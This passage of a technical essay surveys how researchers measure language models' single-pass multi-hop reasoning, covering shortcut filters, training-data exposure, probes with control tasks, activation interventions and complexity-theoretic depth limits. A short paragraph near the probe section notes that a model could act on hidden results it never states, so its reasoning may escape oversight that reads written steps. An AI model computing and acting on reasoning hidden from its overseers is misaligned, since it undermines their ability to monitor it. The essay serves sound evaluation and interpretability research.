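Testers can avoid this problem by using only real facts, but then the training data may already contain the answers. Balesni and colleagues also gave commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4.5 real two-hop questions, and the models answered some of them correctly without written reasoning. For that reason, the researchers don't treat these correct answers as firm evidence of reasoning.

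The problem also affects other no-CoT tests. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solve school mathematics problems from a public benchmark with no written steps. To test whether the models remember the solutions, the researchers alter the problems in two ways. The first is a small edit that changes the meaning and therefore the answer, so a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer. The second changes only the wording, which should not affect a model that reasons but may cause one that remembers the original text to fail.

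Two-hop questions allow subtler shortcuts, because a model can be right even if the complete question and its answer were not in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the correct answer, the United States, by working out that she was born in 1984. But it could also give that answer because "United States" often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

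To exclude such answers, the researchers filtered both the questions and the models' responses:

1. They left out questions with another obvious link between the start and the answer, such as those where the host country was also the person's country of birth.
2. They left out questions whose bridge entity was easy to guess from the name, as with the country of the University of Washington.
3. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training sets and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of them.
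4. They discarded a correct answer if the model also gave it when the question omitted the person's name or the description of the year.
5. They discarded responses that listed several candidates or stated the bridge entity before the answer.

This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models. A model's score was the share it answered correctly among those where it knew both single facts, after the last two filters. The two best models obtained the following scores without written reasoning:

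| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A typical country question names a university and asks for the national anthem of the country it is in. A typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain person was born. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, and its score depended much less on the type of bridge.

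The overall score mostly reflects the mix of questions. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), partly because the document search removed most of the others. If half the questions had used countries as the bridge and half had used years, both models would have scored about 45%. Someone could cite the same results as evidence either that GPT-4o can hardly combine facts or that it usually can. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two-hop failures in general as "unstable across domains and settings".

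The country scores come from at most 166 questions, and fewer after the filters, but a difference of more than 75 points is far too large to be due to chance. The scores also stayed high when Yang and colleagues used Google to extend the search for shared documents to the whole web. They suspect that models do well on countries because their training text often mentions facts about countries together or in combination, but their test doesn't confirm this.

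### How much shortcuts inflate a score

To estimate the effect of their filters, Yang and colleagues built a second set of questions with almost the same mix of types but no filtering. Models scored about three times as high on the unfiltered set, on average. They also checked an older dataset of two-hop questions about celebrities against a single public training set. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one training document. This was true of every question about the capital of a celebrity's country of birth.

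But a shared document does not prove that the model took a shortcut. GPT-4o may have been trained on text saying that Scarlett Johansson is American and still have worked out the host of the 1984 Olympics from her year of birth. Famous people are more likely to share a document with any given answer, so the filter also removes many of the entities that models recall facts about most reliably. Part of the threefold difference may therefore come from the remaining questions being harder. Another part comes from responses that stated the bridge entity first, which the unfiltered test did not exclude.

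The filtered scores may also be too low, because the models saw no solved examples. Yang and colleagues left them out to avoid bias from the choice of examples, so in an elicitation study, the 5.7% and 6.7% would count as plain-prompt scores. The models also date from 2024. *ImplicitHop* reports much higher two-hop scores, but it used different questions as well as newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models have improved.

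One result from the study is stronger evidence of real two-hop reasoning, though on a small scale. OLMo 7B is an open model whose full training data is available in order, so the researchers could check that the starting entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. In 110 cases, the model knew both single facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of these, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. Even a small model can therefore sometimes combine facts it has never seen together.

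### What the training text has to contain

Whether a model can combine two facts seems to depend on how its training text presented them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by controlling all of a model's training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and other attributes. Everyone had biographies that stated these facts individually, but only one of two groups also appeared in text that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. Nobody had a friend or an enemy in the other group.

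The researchers trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the first group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the second group. These are some of the results:

| Extra training text about the first group | First group, two-hop | Second group, one-hop | Second group, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in a structured data format | 1% | 97% | 1% |
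| Combined facts, with the friend's name | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Combined facts, without the friend's name | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and structured data | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Text that named the friend did not help on its own, perhaps because the model could take the name from the text instead of retrieving it. Text that omitted the name helped a lot, but only for people who appeared in it. For the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% in all nine conditions. In some of those conditions the models could also no longer recall many single facts about this group, but in four of the nine they still recalled at least 80%. In a version without the extra text, enlarging the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

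Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra text taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. If so, even the 76% comes partly from memory, and a tester who saw only the first group would have overestimated the model's ability to reason.

They conclude that a model must see combined facts during pretraining before it can combine facts itself. This requirement may apply to the bridge entity but not to the starting entity, which would reconcile it with the experiment with Scala. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in any text that combined facts, but Scala is real, and Llama had presumably read many sentences that refer to it indirectly or link it to its creator. In Karmim and colleagues' second group, neither the people nor their friends had appeared in such text.

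Two other experiments fit this explanation. In the triplets that Balesni and colleagues held back for their test, the spouses had never appeared in a two-hop question either. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this condition with artificial facts in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example.

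Balesni and colleagues propose a possible explanation. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Two-hop reasoning requires one internal representation to serve both purposes, but training on single facts doesn't make the two match. Writing the name down turns the output into an input. Zhang and Chen's results give this idea some support. They built models that run their layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as an input token. Two of the three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer, but when the models were trained on every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

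### More hops need much more data

Models can learn a general ability to combine facts if they see enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". A two-hop question might ask for the teacher of someone's instructor, and longer questions add more relations. The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy on new questions exceeded 80%.

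| Hops | Training questions that were enough | Share of all possible questions | Enough if easier questions came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

Accuracy was only 6% with half of the four-hop training questions, but 100% with all two million. Seven out of eight possible questions were not in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. In this training set, each bridge entity of the two-hop task appeared in an average of about 200 two-hop questions, whereas the held-back spouses in Balesni and colleagues' experiment appeared in none.

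The amount of data needed depends mainly on the number of possible combinations of relations, not on the length of the chain itself. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations of two, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough even for four hops.

The need for more training data with each additional hop may also explain why models do badly on three-hop and four-hop questions. They may have enough layers but too few examples of the relevant combinations in their training text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred three-hop questions is therefore a weak test if the model has to learn the skill from scratch. Yao and colleagues used artificial sentences and models of at most 770 million parameters, so their results are a poor guide to how much text a large model needs. However, GPT-2 versions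 with ordinary pretraining also needed far more data for additional hops.

### Which documents a model reads together

Testers usually know even less about how developers arranged the training text. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence to save computation. To study the effects, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models further on Wikipedia articles and asked them questions that required information from several articles (*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*).

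When Gemma 2 2B was given one article per sequence, it answered 58.6% of the questions in one benchmark correctly. With four related articles per sequence it answered 64.6% correctly, and with ten it answered 57.7%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers prevented the model from attending from one article to another. Packing the same articles together every time gave 57.0% accuracy, lower than with one article per sequence. Putting related articles in the same sequence seems to help the model, as long as the combinations vary.

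The models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so these were not no-CoT tests. "Latent" in the title meant only that the models had no access to the original documents. The gain may therefore come from better recall rather than better single-pass reasoning. The study still shows that two models can learn from the same articles and differ by several points because of how their developers grouped the articles.

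Packing also complicates the search for shared documents. If a model can attend across document boundaries, it may have been trained on a celebrity's biography and a list of Olympic hosts in one sequence, even if no document contains both. Random packing would seldom put a particular pair together, so this probably affects few of Yang and colleagues' questions. But a developer who deliberately groups related documents would have to search whole training sequences, as the researchers did for OLMo.

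### Controls for a no-CoT test

A credible test of two-hop reasoning without written steps needs at least these controls:

- Ask about each single fact separately, and score the two-hop question only if the model knows both.
- Use questions whose starting entity and answer do not appear together in the training text, or combine one invented fact with one real one.
- Remove the starting entity or the first relation from the question, and discard correct answers that the model still gives.
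- Change a fact in the prompt so that the answer changes, where the test allows it, and separately change only the wording.
- Check that the response does not state the bridge entity before the answer.
- Report results separately for each type of bridge entity, with the number of questions.
- Try solved examples, repetition and filler before reporting a low score, and compare the probability of the correct answer with that of shuffled answers.
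- Before treating a failure as a limit, show that the same model and prompt succeed on a version of the task that should be within reach.

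## What do probes and interventions find that the answer does not show?

These controls all apply to a model's answers, but researchers can also look inside the network for results that the answer lacks. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the name of a singer, from a model's internal states. An intervention changes those states to see whether the output changes too. If a probe finds "Yoko Ono" inside a model that answers "John Lennon", whether the model deserves credit for the question depends on how the probe got the name and whether the model could have used it.

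### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models know more facts than they state. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the model's intermediate states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method ranks the answers better than every external method by a statistically significant margin.

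One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six possible answers, all using Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
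| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The first two methods are external. The probe is internal, and it ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They also trained a probe on other questions to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's internal state after the question and answer. The probe ranked answers better than the best external method for all three models and all four types of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and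 only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These results measure knowledge rather than reasoning, because every question asks for a single fact, either someone's spouse or the manufacturer, record label or author of something. A model could have stored whom John Lennon married and still be unable to use that fact to answer the two-hop question about *Imagine*. The probe also reads a state that already includes the candidate answer, so it tests whether the model recognises an answer, which is easier than producing one.

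The 40% is a difference in ranking, and the effect on accuracy is much smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the answer that the model was most likely to write gave 22.3%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the samples, but that requires already knowing the correct answer, which makes the probe unnecessary.

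The best external method was to ask the model whether a given answer is true. This only takes a different prompt, and it is much of the reason Llama's remaining gap is small. A tester who has only asked a model to produce answers should therefore try asking it to check them before examining its internal states.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar gap in a classification task. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to give each query three labels for the capabilities it requires, and probes were trained to read the same labels from the model's internal states. In 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model's own answer did not, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. But the probes learned from a whole training set, and the model saw only four examples in its prompt. Some of the difference may come from the extra training, so a fairer comparison would fine-tune the model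 on the same labels.

### Steering that sets off written reasoning

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that changing a single internal feature can raise accuracy almost as much as a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between a step-by-step prompt and a direct one. They then strengthened one of these features at that token only and let the model continue.

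The table gives results on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

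The token counts show that the steered models write out their working, usually more briefly than with a CoT prompt. The Qwen models do so even when the prompt contains a marker meant to turn written reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B's 49-point gain therefore shows how much writing helps, not what the model can do in a single pass.

In a more relevant comparison from the same study, He and colleagues added the average difference between the model's states under the two prompts, rather than strengthening one feature. On a set of logic puzzles, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 56% while its answers stayed three tokens long. That could be a real no-CoT gain, but it comes from a single run, and the same method raised Qwen3 4B by only 0.4 points and Gemma 3 4B not at all. A proper test would steer the model and then supply the opening of the answer, so that the model couldn't write any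 steps first.

The feature may still help explain why models that usually explain first do badly when they have to answer at once. If one feature largely determines whether a model starts explaining, a tester could try weakening it to get cleaner immediate answers, but this might also impair the model. When He and colleagues weakened 25 such features in Qwen3 4B during written reasoning, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its outputs did not get shorter. The features evidently affect more than whether the model writes out its reasoning.

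### How far ahead a model computes

If models solved problems before writing anything, a probe should find the answer in their states at the start of the reasoning. To test this, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on states from throughout the written reasoning of two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the test tasks. They used the probes to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer on 12 tasks.

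One task was parity, which asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer before it starts to count. But in the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 after the model counted each of the three digits before the last. The probability rose to 0.97 once the model had counted the last digit. In another task, which asks whether a path connects two points, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

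On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probes did find signs of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues think these signs reflect a rough impression, not a worked-out plan. On almost all tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the model itself was when it had to answer without written reasoning.

That comparison also limits what the study shows about single-pass ability. If a model can answer a question immediately but a probe cannot find the answer at the start of its written reasoning, the probe's score understates what the model could do. Presumably a model that is about to write its steps has little need to compute the answer at the first token. The short planning horizon is good evidence that models depend on written steps when they can write them, but it doesn't set an upper limit on no-CoT scores. For parity, though, the probe's score and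 the accuracy of immediate answers were both close to chance.

The study also includes a case where a probe's success could be mistaken for evidence of planning. On parity, the probe predicted the length of the reasoning quite well from the start. The model counts the digits one by one, so a longer list leads to longer reasoning, and the probe could predict this from the length of the list alone.

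### Turning a state into sentences

A probe tests for one quantity that its designer has chosen. An activation verbalizer describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences, so the researcher does not have to know what to look for. To build one, researchers train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a single internal state, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description should contain.

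In 2026, researchers tested publicly available verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately. In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma gave the right answer, 2, and the verbalizer's description of its state just before the answer included the slope formula and the intermediate value 14/7.

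Most descriptions were much less informative. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Of the descriptions for those 45, 84% mentioned the answer, but only 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning. Only one of the descriptions for the 78 problems Gemma got wrong contained anything resembling such a chain.

A verbalizer's description may be a guess even when it is convincing. When the researchers changed one number in a problem, the verbalizers reconstructed the resulting states less accurately than if they had always used the average state. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the problems, could write descriptions that worked as well as the verbalizers' own when the researchers kept the best of ten. A verbalizer could therefore be inferring the problem and the likely answer, then making up a plausible method to connect them. At present, verbalizers may show parts of a model's single-pass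 reasoning, but not reliably. Their failure to show reasoning is also only weak evidence that there was none, partly because Gemma solved only 15% of the full set and may often have been guessing.

### When the probe does the work

The same suspicion applies to any probe trained on labelled examples, because it may learn to compute the answer itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that powerful probes can learn relationships that the language model does not use. The paper's own probes for long-range planning gave inconclusive results.

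A probe can also succeed by picking up a feature other than the one it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a statistical test ruled out chance. But the three kinds of problem also differed in format, which entirely explained the result.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. The researcher trains a second, identical probe on a control task whose labels are random, so that the language model cannot have learned them. In their example, the real task is to identify a word's part of speech, and the control gives every distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. The difference between the two scores is the probe's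 selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has identified the singer's spouse by the time it has read a song title. The tester collects ten songs by each of 100 singers and trains a probe on eight songs per singer to name the spouse from the model's state at the title. The remaining 200 songs are for the test. Even if the state contains only the singer's name, the probe could name the spouse by learning from the training songs who is married to whom. As a control, the tester assigns each singer a random name from the list of spouses and trains an identical probe to give that name. The results below are invented.

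| Probe's task | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the singer's real spouse | 140 | 70% |
| Name the randomly assigned spouse | 110 | 55% |
| Selectivity | | 15 points |

The control shows that a probe can get more than half of the names right just by learning the pairs. Without the control, the 70% would seem to show that the model often finds the spouse but fails to name them, since the model's best no-CoT score in the earlier example was 48%.

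The 15-point gap may understate the share of questions where the model had found the spouse, because the probe may have memorised some spouses that were also present in the state. To estimate the share, we can assume that the probe memorises real pairs as easily as random ones, and that whether it memorises a pair is independent of whether the state contains the spouse. Memorising then leaves 45% of the questions unanswered, and the real probe gets a third of those right: (70 − 55) ÷ (100 − 55) = 33%. On this estimate, the probe result is no evidence that the model could score above 48%.

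Controls can give clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks that track parity scored at least 99.97%, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% expected by chance. Simpler probes tend to be more selective. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, and were more selective.

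But a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random control. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, yet other tests in the paper suggested that it was the best at reading the model rather than learning the task itself. The paper questions the assumption that a model's states contain nothing that helps with random labels. For example, a state that identifies a word makes it easy to look up any label attached to that word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the model's states. Like the EDL measure for fine-tuning, this reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final score.

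A control also has to match the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers took states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into runs where it had to answer directly. They then trained probes to predict which insertions would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The states therefore held some information about success beyond their position, but they came from written reasoning, so they are not evidence that the model could have produced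 them in a single pass.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by using a method that isn't trained on the right answers. The logit lens, for example, has no training on the task, so it cannot have learned who is married to whom. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did need training, but only to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they tested it on facts that were not in its training data.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

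Even with a good control, a probe shows only that a state contains some information, and the model may never use it. The best way to find out whether the model uses it is to change the information and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as Brauer and colleagues did when they transplanted the contents of filler positions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to several of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers first built a new tool for reading the model's states, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the state would affect the model's present and later outputs, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. The lens turns a state into a ranked list of words that the state inclines the model to write at some point, even if the model never writes them. It agrees with the logit lens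 in the last layers but also gives readable results in somewhat earlier ones.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the components of the state that stood for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps changed the answer to match the new bridge entity in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

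The component for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without a second lookup. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has the answer. Intermediate values also appeared before the answer in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21 the top rank about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers. A separate intervention confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where the lens found it.

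The models could also calculate while they wrote about something else. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. None of this was visible in the copied sentence. The researchers had asked for the calculation, so the test doesn't show that models do this on their own.

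These experiments also showed that most of what a probe detected had little direct effect on the answer. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each bridge entity and divided what it found into a small part that the Jacobian lens could express, typically 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping only the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, and in just 6% when the researchers also held the small part fixed.

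A model may also use a representation for one task but not for another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so it must have had another way to keep track of the language.

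A model may also be using information that researchers fail to decode. Sonnet 4.5 could break lines of text at the right width while the lens showed no number for their length. The number appeared only when a question required it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a similar result from tests of several models on many tasks. In 5 of 72 combinations, researchers could steer the model's output with an internal vector even though two kinds of lens and a small neural-network probe had failed to find the answer.

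The results of interventions can be hard to interpret. A swap can push a network into a state it would never normally reach, so the effect may not reflect how the network usually works. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction from a state does not test whether the model needs the information. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

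The Claude experiments mostly explain how models reach correct answers, whereas an elicitation gap concerns wrong answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at a model's errors in a task with about 50 possible values. A probe on the last layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these errors, compared with about 2% by chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the correct value was "present but not used". It shows that these errors need not come from missing information, but a trained probe may extract a value that the model could not have selected.

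*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such claims, using yes/no questions about cause and effect. The researchers accept that a model encodes the right answer only if a probe meets three conditions:

1. It reads the right answer from the model's state.
2. It reads the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the direction of cause and effect.
3. Sham and random versions of the probe do no better than chance.

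They then subtract the accuracy of the model's own yes/no answers from the probe's accuracy. They also choose which layer to probe using one type of question and test it on others, so that they don't pick a layer that scored highest by chance. The second condition guards against a probe that reads only the wording. None of the three conditions shows that the model uses the information, so testing that still requires an intervention.

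### When a decodable result belongs in the elicitation gap

A correct result that only a probe can read is not part of the elicitation gap, because the model never gives it as an answer. It can still lead a tester to a better method. If a probe suggests that a model recognises the right spouse, the tester can ask the model to check a list of names, or fine-tune it lightly on immediate answers. Any improvement in its answers counts towards the gap, whatever the probe found.

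If no prompt or fine-tuning brings the result out, the tester can report it separately. Suppose the model in the earlier example gets 104 of the 200 questions wrong with its best prompt. For 20 of these, a well-controlled probe finds the correct spouse, and strengthening what the probe found makes the model give the right answer. The measured gap is still 18 points, but the 20 questions are a reason to suspect that a better prompt could widen it by up to 10 points. The probe's findings alone would be much weaker evidence. The tester should also report successes from back-patching separately.

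The tester also needs to check which result the probe found. If it found Lennon but not Yoko Ono, the model completed only the first hop, and the question still counts as a failure. DeepSeek V3's wrong additions were usually incomplete in the same way.

For oversight, whether a model uses information matters more than whether a prompt can bring it out. A model could act on a result it never states, but a result that only a probe can use does not pose this risk. Forecasts of opaque reasoning should therefore include any hidden result that changes what the model does, even if it never appears in an answer or raises a test score.

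## What limits single-pass reasoning from above?

An upper limit on what a model can work out in one pass has to come from the design of the network, because better prompts, fine-tuning and probes can raise an estimate but cannot show that it is the maximum. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so a long enough series of steps will not fit in one pass.

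### Counting the layers

Two steps are dependent if the second needs the result of the first. If every dependent step takes k layers, a network with L layers can do at most L ÷ k of them in one pass. For example, a model with 60 layers could do at most 60 ÷ k lookups in one pass to answer a question that requires a chain of them, such as where the spouse of a song's performer was born.

- At two layers per lookup, the model can follow at most 60 ÷ 2 = 30 links.
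- At ten layers per lookup, it can follow at most 60 ÷ 10 = 6 links.

We can't tell from the architecture which figure is right, because the number of layers a lookup takes depends on what the model has learned. Ten layers seems closer to the measurements, since in Biran and colleagues' tests of LLaMA 2 13B the final answer appeared about nine layers after the bridge entity. But many models already fail at two links, well short of even six, so a shortage of layers overall can't explain those failures.

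This limit no longer applies if the model writes each result down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. In its test on combining rearrangements of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five answers.

### What complexity theory excludes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Problems outside this class probably include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and a general form of planning.

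The result depends on several assumptions:

- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption matters little, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same limit with far more precision than is practical.
- The number of layers does not grow with the input.
- The harder problems really do lie outside TC⁰. This is a standard conjecture, but nobody has proved it.
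- The model must answer exactly, for inputs of every length. A transformer may still solve small cases, or get most of the large ones right.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a model can keep track of a changing state, such as the order of five objects, over inputs of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

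These results do not establish how long an input must be before a 60-layer model fails. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) address this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of links joins two points. The problem probably lies outside TC⁰, in which case no transformer of fixed depth could solve it for graphs of every size. Yet they calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion. Every two extra layers double the number of points the model can handle, so 60 layers would be enough for more than a million.

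### Long chains that fit into few layers

A path through a million points can have far more than 30 links. The network can handle it because it does not have to follow the path one link at a time. Suppose a prompt lists who points to whom: Ann to Bo, Bo to Cy, Cy to Di, and Di to Ed. In the first round, Ann's position looks up where Bo points and stores Cy, who is two links away, while Cy's position does the same and stores Ed. In the second round, Ann's position looks up what Cy's position has stored and reaches Ed, four links away. Each round doubles the distance:

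| Layers per lookup | Rounds in 60 layers | Links followed one at a time | Links followed by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 2⁶ = 64 |

The limit for the same model therefore ranges from six links to a billion, depending on the method and on how many layers each lookup takes. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can take, but its method may need far fewer of these steps than a person would.

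Doubling works here because the prompt contains every link, so each link has a position that can store results. A model that must recall the links from its weights doesn't start with those positions. Trained models also fall far short of what the theory allows. The models in *ImplicitHop*, for example, usually failed to name a point just two steps away in a graph. But models trained on a single task can learn efficient parallel methods. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track a changing state, the depth required grew with the logarithm of the input's length, as their theory predicted.

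### Why filler adds width but not depth

A 60-layer model reading a 100-token question performs 6,000 layer updates in one pass, one for each layer at each position. Adding 300 dots raises the total to 24,000, but any route from the question to the answer still passes through at most 60 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that an idealised transformer with enough filler can solve every problem in TC⁰ and none outside it. Solving problems outside TC⁰ would require more depth, for example from running the same layers repeatedly (looping). *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or the width of the model.

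Pfau and colleagues designed tasks that should benefit from this extra width. In the main one, 3SUM, a model receives a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 groups of three, but a model can check them all at once. Each dot can add one pair, the next layer can check for a third number that completes it, and the answer position can check whether any dot has a match.

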